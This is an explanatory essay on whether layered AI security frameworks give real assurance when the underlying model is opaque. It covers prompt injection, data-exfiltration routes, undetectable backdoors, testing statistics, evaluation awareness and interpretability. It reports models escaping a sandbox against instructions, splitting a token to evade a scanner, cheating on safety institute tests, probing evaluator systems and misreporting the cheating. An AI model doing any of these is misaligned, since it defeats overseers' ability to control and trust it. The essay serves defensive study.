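# Whether a layered security framework can give real assurance for AI systems whose components are opaque

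## Assurance, layers and opaque components

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system holds under stated conditions, based on evidence that others can check. Regulators and buyers have long asked for it from the makers of aircraft and medical devices, and now ask for it from companies whose products run on large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and respond to input with text or instructions to other software. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training, rather than from written rules. No one can yet tell from the weights how the model will behave in every situation. Companies therefore surround the model with further protections, including filters on its inputs and outputs, software that monitors what it does, and limits on what it can access. Specialists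 disagree about how much assurance these layers can give while the model itself remains opaque.

### Assurance, security, trust and compliance

The definition above follows NIST, the US standards institute, whose glossary describes assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. NIST adds that assurance is relative to a specific set of claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An older NIST definition describes assurance as confidence that a system's features and procedures enforce its security policy. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, follows that definition closely. NIST's entry for *System Assurance* is much stricter, requiring justified confidence that a system works as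 intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether planted or accidental. The general definition lets a developer choose and support a narrower claim.

Security is the actual state of the system. An attacker either can or cannot get the customer records out, whether or not anyone has grounds for an opinion. A system can be secure without assurance, and a well-supported claim that it is secure can still be false. Trust is an attitude, and people can come to it for poor reasons. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that a well-written explanation from an AI system may lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence.

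Compliance means meeting a rule. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks a company whether its AI agent has its own identity with narrow credentials and whether it keeps a clear record of its actions. A "yes" establishes that a control exists. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* is broader, with a table of fifteen families of controls across design, development, deployment and operation. A company could confirm that it has every family in the table and still not know how often a malicious email gets past the controls.

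### A company assistant and two claims about it

Consider an assistant that a company has built on a language model. It reads email from outside the company, can open customer records and can send messages. Employees use it to answer routine enquiries and to summarise contracts. The company would like assurance of two claims:

- Claim A: no customer record leaves the company without an employee's approval.
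- Claim B: the assistant's contract summaries do not mislead staff.

Claim A is a boundary property, a claim about which actions and data may leave the system, and an engineer can check it without understanding the model's reasoning. A program can hold every outgoing message until an employee presses a button, whatever led the model to write it. But the claim only requires approval, and an employee can approve a message without reading it carefully. Dykstra lists this gap between recorded approvals and meaningful human judgment among the weaknesses that attackers can use. The claim also has to cover every route by which data can leave the system. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes attackers who get an agent to put sensitive data into the address of a web page it then visits, or into an image link that leaks the data when the image loads on the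 user's screen.

Claim B is a content property, meaning a claim about the meaning or quality of what the model says. To check it, someone has to read the contract and the summary and decide what would mislead a reader. The claim can also be false without an attacker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies fabrication as a normal failure of generative systems.

Neither claim can be assured until the company states the environment, the attacker and the failure rate it will tolerate. The environment includes the version of the model, the tools connected to it and the settings of the mail system. Evidence often comes from a different environment. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) coded 120 studies of language models sold as cloud services, 50 of them about defences, and found that researchers evaluate defences on production services at less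 than half the rate at which they evaluate attacks.

Zhou and colleagues also show how much a security claim depends on the attacker it assumes. They define six classes of attacker, from a user who can only send queries to a provider who sees every prompt. Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions, assumes a malicious user and an honest provider. Work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, assumes a malicious third party and an innocent user. Evidence obtained under one of these assumptions does not apply under the other. For claim A, the obvious attacker is an outsider who can send the company email, and a defence that stops this person may do nothing against a dishonest employee or someone who tampered with the model before the company bought it.

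If the assistant reads 2,000 outside emails a day and leaks a record once in every 100,000 emails, it leaks one every fifty days on average. Some businesses might accept that, but a hospital should not. The figure applies only to ordinary mail, because an attacker looks for an email that works and sends it again. The failure rate in claim A therefore has to refer to attempts by a stated attacker with stated resources.

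### What the layers are

A layered framework, which security engineers also call defence in depth, combines protections so that if one fails, another should still prevent or limit the harm. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a well-documented example. Google's *Why SAIF?* presents it as a public version, introduced in 2023, of the framework the company uses for its own AI, and says it is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI products. Its six core elements are mostly organisational, such as bringing AI into an organisation's existing detection and response work. The engineering is in its risk map, which *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) explains. The map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, places 15 risks among these parts and matches each risk to controls. A second version of SAIF adds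 guidance on agents, which are systems in which a model acts through software tools.

SAIF also has a group of assurance controls, which includes red teaming (attacks that an organisation commissions against its own systems) and vulnerability management. These activities produce the evidence. SAIF gives a company a good list of things to build and test, but support for claim A would have to come from tests and analysis of the company's own assistant.

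Other developers divide the work differently, and OpenAI uses four layers, but most schemes draw from the same set of protections. Suppose an outsider sends the company an invoice query containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward a customer's file to an outside address.

The model's training is the first obstacle to the attack. Developers show the model many examples of such attacks and train it to ignore the embedded instruction. This adversarial training makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. The underlying difficulty, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the outsider's email all reach the model as tokens (fragments of text) in one sequence, and nothing in current models enforces the difference in authority between them.

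Input and output filters examine the text before and after the model handles it. Some are small AI models, which Díaz and colleagues call guard models, trained to recognise language that looks like an instruction in places where only data should appear. Others are ordinary programs with fixed rules. Grzelak and colleagues think the rule-based filters can reach high assurance on structural questions, such as whether the input stays within a safe subset of a markup language, but whether a sentence is an attack is not a structural question.

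A monitor watches the assistant's actions and, where the developer has access to it, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. How well this works depends on monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can detect bad behaviour from a model's actions and written reasoning. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates written reasoning as strong evidence against error and unintended drift, but as no evidence against an adversary who controls the component that produces it.

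Permissions limit which tools and data the assistant can use. Google's version is a policy engine, a program outside the model that intercepts each requested action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Díaz and colleagues describe a rule that blocks any purchase above $500 and asks for confirmation between $100 and $500. Another rule stops an agent from sending external email just after it has processed data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves, which is close to claim A. A trusted program that enforces a written policy in this way is called a reference monitor. It can control only the actions that pass through it. Complete mediation requires every security-relevant action to do so, and an assistant with one forgotten route to the internet fails that condition however good the policy is.

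Finally, the sandbox is a closed environment in which the assistant and any code it writes must run, such as a virtual machine with no access to the rest of the company's network. Grzelak and colleagues consider output filters a useful addition but say the fundamental assurance comes from the sandbox's limits.

These protections differ in how much they depend on the model. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For claim A, a designer would want that base to include the reference monitor, the approval screen, the mail gateway and the sandbox, but not the model. Unless an employee checks each summary against the contract, the base for claim B includes the model, because the model writes the summary. *The AAM/5C Model* makes a similar distinction. It rates action control as strong for limiting what an agent can reach, but does not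 extend that rating to abuse within those limits.

### Four sources of opacity

A component is opaque if no available method can derive its behaviour on untested inputs from its design, code or weights. People also use "opaque" more loosely for anything they cannot see into, which covers problems with quite different remedies. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguished deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity arising from machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, builds on Burrell with six forms of opacity in AI governance and asks whether disclosure would remove each one. Four sources of opacity matter to a company that wants assurance about a component.

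A component may be opaque because its supplier withholds access. Most customers have black-box access, so they see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access would also show them its weights and internal activity. Rost gives COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of opacity that comes only from secrecy. Its maker protects the method as a trade secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. More access removes this kind of opacity, but customers of language models have less leverage than courts to get it. Zhou and colleagues found that a customer cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation, and that a customer who buys through a reseller cannot verify which model is answering without extra mechanisms.

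An AI system can remain too complex to understand even after its supplier has disclosed everything about it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that a system may be understandable in principle but not in practice, even to a competent person, because it has too many nodes and weights for anyone to go through, and that machine learning systems are often opaque in principle as well. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) adds that full access to a model's weights may not reveal the causal path to a particular output. Researchers still need white-box access to study the problem.

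AI systems also lack a complete written specification of correct behaviour. A conventional program can be wrong in a definite sense, because someone wrote down what it should do. Dykstra observes that the goals, prompts and policies people give to agents are not complete specifications and need interpretation. Claim B, for example, does not define "mislead". A summary that leaves out a renewal clause might mislead the finance department but be adequate for someone who only wants the delivery date. More access to the model would not help, because the model does not contain the missing definition. The company could write a narrower requirement, such as that every summary must give the termination date exactly as the contract has it, but the assurance would then cover less than claim B.

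An attacker who controls training data can also hide behaviour by planting a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists backdoors in models as invisible to inspection and recommends behavioural evaluation, digital signatures and provenance records instead. Hidden behaviour may also arise without an attacker. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently during the test. Rost argues that an evaluator with the weights and training logs may still be unable to determine what such a model will do in deployment. Records of where the data and weights came from can narrow down who had the opportunity to tamper, and white-box study may find some hidden behaviour, but neither justifies concluding that none is left.

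### The sceptical argument

The case against layered frameworks starts from the opacity that access does not cure. It has five premises:

1. Assurance must cover inputs that nobody has tried, including inputs that an attacker picks.
2. Testing samples too few of these inputs to support a claim about the rest.
3. Interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal activity what it is computing, does not close the gap.
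4. Layers fail together, so several of them are not much better than one.
5. No layer's guarantee is independent of the model.

Therefore a layered framework gives little assurance beyond its test record.

The requirement to cover untried inputs follows from the claims themselves. Claim A covers every email that an outsider might send next year, and the company's test set contains none of them. The sceptic can quote the developers on the limits of testing. Grzelak and colleagues write that testing a sample of inputs "cannot rule out undesirable behaviors elicited by a different, maliciously-crafted input". They add that a model may answer the same prompt differently at different times, so a few good results in a row show less than they would for ordinary code. More generally, Dykstra writes that a passing test is evidence of the behaviour that the test exercises.

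Interpretability matters to the argument because it offers an alternative to testing. If researchers could derive from a model's internals how it will treat an email nobody has sent yet, the model would no longer be an opaque component in the sense used here. The sceptic can accept that present methods find something, but has to maintain that they fall well short of such predictions.

The dispute over the premise about layers concerns how the layers' chances of missing an attack combine. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m<sub>i</sub>*, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through all *n* layers with probability *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × … × *m<sub>n</sub>*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents this calculation as the real content of the case for defence in depth, and criticises the general practice of recommending layers without stating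 how much protection each one adds. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. If all three miss the same attacks, they together miss one in ten, and the extra two add nothing. Engineers call the failure of several layers for one shared reason a common-cause failure. In the company assistant, the main model and the guard model might both fail to recognise the same phrasing as an instruction because they learned from similar text.

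Developers sometimes rely on their layers being independent without arguing that they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider as saying that if one layer is compromised the "others remain effective". The reviewers found no specific justification for the claim that the measures would be sufficient, and gave the provider 10 per cent on that criterion.

The last premise is the most ambitious. A reference monitor and a sandbox are ordinary software that engineers can inspect and test, but the sceptic replies that the protection they provide still depends on the model. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that a simple static rule cannot easily distinguish an email that an employee wanted from one that carries stolen data, because in both cases the agent has read a document and then sent a message. In practice, that judgement may fall to another model or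 to an employee who relies on the assistant's description of what it is about to send. A sufficiently capable model might also find a flaw in the sandbox.

Designers of agent systems dispute this. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system with four layers and calls the layer that relies on the model to follow instructions the most brittle. The other three isolate the agent's code, keep credentials out of its reach and restrict its network traffic, all at a level the agent cannot manipulate through natural language. In Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, two Google engineers similarly recommend leaving the reasoning to the model and having the infrastructure enforce strict limits.

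The argument needs all five premises. Interpretability, independent layers and guarantees from outside the model are three separate ways to learn about untested inputs, and the conclusion follows only if all three fail. They may fail for some claims but not others. A rule that holds back outgoing messages is directly relevant to claim A but gives no evidence about whether a contract summary is accurate, so the sceptic could be right about one of the company's two claims and wrong about the other.

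## What testing can show about an opaque component

Test results can support a claim about untried inputs if the tests are a fair sample of those inputs, just as a poll can support a claim about people who weren't polled. The strength of the claim depends on the number of tests, and calculating it requires no knowledge of the component's internals, so opacity alone doesn't prevent such claims. But strong claims need a great many tests, and a fair sample is often hard to get.

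### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose a component fails on a randomly chosen input with probability *p*, and a tester runs *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so the tester can rule out every value of *p* for which that probability is below 5 per cent. The largest value left is the solution of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is

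*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it a 95 per cent upper limit. The percentage describes the procedure. If the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one such run in twenty would have no failures.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day within that limit, at 10 million sessions a day |
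|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

A developer with 100,000 clean tests still cannot rule out 300 failures a day in a large service. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. If one of those tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million.

Testing the company assistant is a smaller problem. To support a claim that it leaks at most one customer record per 100,000 outside emails, the company needs about 300,000 test emails without a leak, or 150 days' worth of its mail. A program can run and check these tests for claim A (no record leaves without approval), because it only has to check whether a record left and whether an employee had approved it. Testing claim B (the contract summaries do not mislead staff) requires a human reader for every test.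 If that reader overlooks half of the misleading summaries, the tests limit only the rate of failures the reader would notice, so the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles.

So the company can run enough automated tests on ordinary mail, 300,000 of them, to get real evidence about emails it has not yet received. This evidence holds only if the model and its settings stay as they were during the tests and next year's mail resembles the sample. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) builds the second condition into the quantity it estimates, the probability of misclassification per random input. The method works for any trained model, whatever its internal structure, but the inputs must be drawn at random from the intended use.

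### The cost of showing very high reliability

Engineers worked out the limits of this approach for aircraft software long before language models. Critical equipment in civil aircraft is usually required to have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, so the requirement is not extravagant. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it is met through testing alone takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

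In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure. For a system with a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is over 1.1 million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. One failure is also too few for a satisfactory estimate of the failure probability.

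In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an observer who starts with no view about a system and then watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure should give a probability of *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) to its surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give only a 50% chance to another 1,000. To give the same chance to a billion more hours, the observer must already have watched a billion without a failure. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the tests.

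Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing gains in reliability, because the common faults turn up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

These results do not apply directly to AI systems. Few businesses need a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> from an assistant that answers invoice queries. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that it meets their aircraft target takes about 1.3 years of testing. The assistant is closer to this case than to a flight controller, since a tester can run many copies of it at once.

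In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheaper computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but think confidence now depends more on whether the simulated environment is faithful and the procedure for judging results is correct. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

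### Evidence from design and from earlier products

If testing is too expensive, the missing confidence has to come from other evidence. For ordinary software, some of that evidence comes from the design. Engineers can keep a program simple and change only a small part of a version that has already worked well. They can also prove that the program has certain properties, such as producing an output only if two modules agree. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about all of this. A proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 1993 they thought that no practical problem was yet simple enough for proof to give nearly complete assurance. In 2011 they found that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

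Reading an ordinary program's code gives imperfect evidence of how it will behave, but a learned model mostly cannot supply even that. An engineer can read a short program that holds outgoing messages for approval and check that no branch sends a message early. A language model's weights have no such branches and do not divide into parts with stated jobs. There is also no complete specification to prove the model's behaviour against, and a small amount of further training may change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Inspecting the weights may recover some of the missing evidence, but that evidence would come from research on the finished model, not from its design.

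Developers can also point to their record with earlier models. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful models, there would therefore still be a one in twelve chance that the next one misses its target. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the new model is of the same kind as the earlier ones.

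OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a new model that the company trained to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a sandbox restriction, they would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

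In one case OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then submitted its results. In another case a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole token never passed through the scanner.

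No attacker was involved in either case. The tests did not represent actual use well because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

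OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A developer has little reason to invent failures of its own model, so this part of the account is credible. The evidence for the repair is weaker. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but does not say how many sessions that covers, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the rate of circumvention. The further training may also have introduced new faults. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem for ordinary software, and the only way they saw to gain confidence that a fix had not added a fault was to run the repaired system for a long time.

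### Attackers and repeated attempts

The 3/*n* limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests, and an attacker deliberately chooses different ones. If a phrasing makes the assistant leak a record every time but almost never occurs in ordinary mail, a test set of 300,000 ordinary emails will probably not include it.

Attackers can also succeed without finding anything so reliable. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works is

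1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The filter therefore gives poor protection when emails cost almost nothing to send. The same calculation applies to a run of clean tests. If a red team makes *n* attempts on the assistant and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker who makes *n* similar attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

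Real attack attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from refusals and improves the next email, and a company that notices a burst of strange messages can block the sender. Red teaming can still measure a success rate for the methods that the red team used, but that rate does not cover attackers who use other methods.

### Planted behaviour that queries cannot reveal

A dishonest supplier can also build a failure into the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside supplier to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the model's accuracy on data it has kept back, and the results are good. But the supplier privately sells loan applicants instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the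 loan.

The construction uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The supplier adds a checking routine to the classifier, which reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the classifier works as it should. When the signature is valid, the routine replaces the classifier's answer with one the supplier chose.

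Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind exists for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm that can only query the two versions of the model will find an input on which they differ, unless it has the key. Running more tests does not help, at least up to any number a real tester could run. Seeing some of the altered inputs does not help either, because a tester without the key still cannot use them to produce new ones.

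The theorem is consistent with the 3/*n* limit. The altered inputs are so rare among ordinary ones that the failure rate in ordinary use is practically zero, and the tests measure it correctly. But the bank also wanted to know that nobody could make the classifier fail at will, which no feasible number of queries can establish.

Inspectors who can see the weights might notice the signature routine, which this construction does not hide, but they still could not find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second, much narrower theorem for such inspectors. It covers random Fourier features, a technique for training a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell a clean network from a backdoored one,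 even with all the weights and the training data. To plant the backdoor, the supplier has to tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple type of network under a different assumption.

Both theorems are about classifiers, so neither proves anything about large language models. The signature method seems to carry over to a model that produces text, since it only needs a check on the input and a way to replace the output. The second construction is harder to extend because developers normally go on to train the weights that start out random. Goldwasser and colleagues, who describe this construction as a proof of concept, leave open whether the hidden backdoor would survive that training. The theorems also give no reason to think that an honest developer's model hides such behaviour by accident. But the sceptic is right that a customer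 who does not trust the supplier cannot settle through queries whether the model hides it.

### Whether a model behaves normally under test

Even without an attacker or a dishonest supplier, a model may behave differently in a test than in real work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. Researchers can count only visible signs of awareness, such as a remark in the model's written reasoning that it is being tested, so the true rate may be higher.

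If a model recognises some of its tests, the tester needs to know what proportion it recognises to correct the statistical limit on its failure rate. The cautious approach treats recognised tests as worthless evidence. On that basis, if the model recognises about a fifth of the tests, four-fifths of the sample remains and the limit rises by about a quarter. This loss is tolerable if the remaining tests still represent real use. If the model recognises 99 tests in 100, the limit is a hundred times higher. If it recognises them all, the tests support no claim about its behaviour elsewhere.

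Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many tests for scheming, meaning a model's secret pursuit of aims its developers do not want, relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. A strange remark in a transcript is not enough to show that a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it. To show that, researchers would have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and keep the rest of the task the same.

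In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI reports a different problem with test results. In its cyber tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, while following stated rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules and served as a shortcut to the goal. Every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate of attempted cheating for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 14.1 per cent.

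The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the test software for the answer. One test was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

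Tests can easily catch behaviour this frequent, so in one sense the finding supports the use of testing. But the scores can mislead, because a model that gets the answer by a forbidden route appears to have a skill it may lack, and the score alone does not show which route it took. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

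AISI used another language model to search the transcripts for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Staff also review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected those results. This review takes time, which makes a large *n* harder to achieve. A company that tested its assistant with millions of automated tasks would also have to show that its automatic judge could recognise a false success.

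### Bounds and forecasts for rare failures

Work from 2025 and 2026 answers the sceptic more precisely than a long list of passed tests does. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) distinguishes empirical guarantees, which cover only the inputs tested, from distributional guarantees, which cover a stated distribution of inputs (a rule for how often each kind of input occurs). It ranks both below universal guarantees, which allow no exceptions. The 3/*n* limit is distributional, as are several new methods for language models that the paper describes.

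C<sup>3</sup>LLM puts Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals on the risk that a model fails at some point in a conversation of several turns. These intervals work for any number of failures. When *n* tests produce no failures, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is exactly 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Testing whole conversations matters because, as Moon and Varshney note, the method reveals failure rates that single-question tests miss. The result holds only for the distribution of conversations that the tester has specified. A developer could choose an easy distribution, so the certificate is of little use to a customer who cannot see how the tester generated the conversations.

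Another method, BEAVER, calculates limits on how often a model's outputs satisfy a rule, such as containing no personal data. It works for rules that an output cannot satisfy again after breaking them, for example by disclosing a customer's address. Unlike a confidence interval, these limits do not depend on which outputs happen to be sampled, but they too hold only for specified inputs. A third system, Lumos, is a programming language for precisely defining a distribution of prompts and running statistical certification over it.

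In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet appeared in any test. Most of the team work at the AI company Anthropic. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that draws a refusal in testing may still have, say, a one in a thousand chance of drawing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a pass or a fail because it shows that some queries are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer.

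The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If a fraction 1/*n* of all queries score above ψ, then for large *n* the relationship is approximately a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives a reason to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

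The researchers tested the forecasting method by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making the substance. They forecast risk from small samples of the queries and compared the forecasts with the results from much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 72 per cent of forecasts fell within that range, and the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which modelled the whole range of scores instead of the top few, underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time.

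This is a lot of information to get from a small number of tests, but the result is an estimate, not an upper limit. A risk ten times higher than forecast might well change a decision to release a model. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Their smaller trial with repeated sampling gave good forecasts. The larger samples were also at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a popular service handles billions of queries.

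Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they say they did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's responses. The attacks in their experiment all came from a fixed set of instructions to another model, so the forecasts apply to more attacks of the same kind. The forecasts also would not reveal a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A tester without the key would get the same answers as from a clean model, so there would be no rising trend in near-failures to extrapolate from.

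Continuing to measure after release can reduce the mismatch between tests and use. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts on live traffic, so that the estimates are based on real inputs and can change with them. In the company assistant, the program that holds outgoing messages could log each time the model tried to send a customer record that nobody had asked for. Each entry would record a model failure on real mail that had not yet caused a leak, and a sudden rise in entries might be the first sign of a new attack. Claim B has no equivalent log, because someone has to compare a summary with the contract to find out whether it is misleading.

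## What interpretability can add

Interpretability could in principle fill the gap that testing leaves, but the third premise of the sceptical argument is that it does not yet do so.

Researchers have found many mechanisms inside models, but to support a claim that a model is safe for some use, they would have to show that it contains no mechanism that would cause the harm in question. That requires covering the whole model, including the parts nobody has examined, whereas one example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025) thinks it would be incredibly hard to prove rigorously that a model has no mechanism for deception, because researchers who found none might have missed it.

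Researchers can try to rule out harmful mechanisms by explaining all of the computation that matters in a model. They can also plant faults in models, measure how often an audit finds them, and treat a clean audit like a negative medical test. So far, complete explanations exist only for tiny models, and most of the useful measurements come from planted faults. Assurance is harder if the supplier is dishonest. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some simple networks can contain backdoors that even an inspector with all the weights cannot feasibly detect.

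### What each method can miss

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To build a probe for deception, they run the model on examples labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations at one layer, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The probe can then score new activations with little computation. But the researchers must know in advance which fault to look for and have examples of it, and the probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception in those examples. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team trained harmless models to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these habits triggered the deception probes.

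A learned feature dictionary lets researchers examine a model without deciding beforehand which fault to look for. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider this one of the most promising techniques and note that researchers have applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. However, the description is only approximate, and each label is a guess from examples. A harmful mechanism could be in the activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce, or be spread over several features with harmless-sounding labels.

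Circuit tracing follows a computation to find which internal parts produced a given output. To check the result, researchers might change the activity along one path and see whether the output changes, or swap in activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct and see whether the behaviour stays the same. This gives better evidence about causes than a probe does, but only for the outputs that the researchers chose to study. If a mechanism responds only to a rare phrase that none of the studied inputs contains, the trace will not show what the mechanism does.

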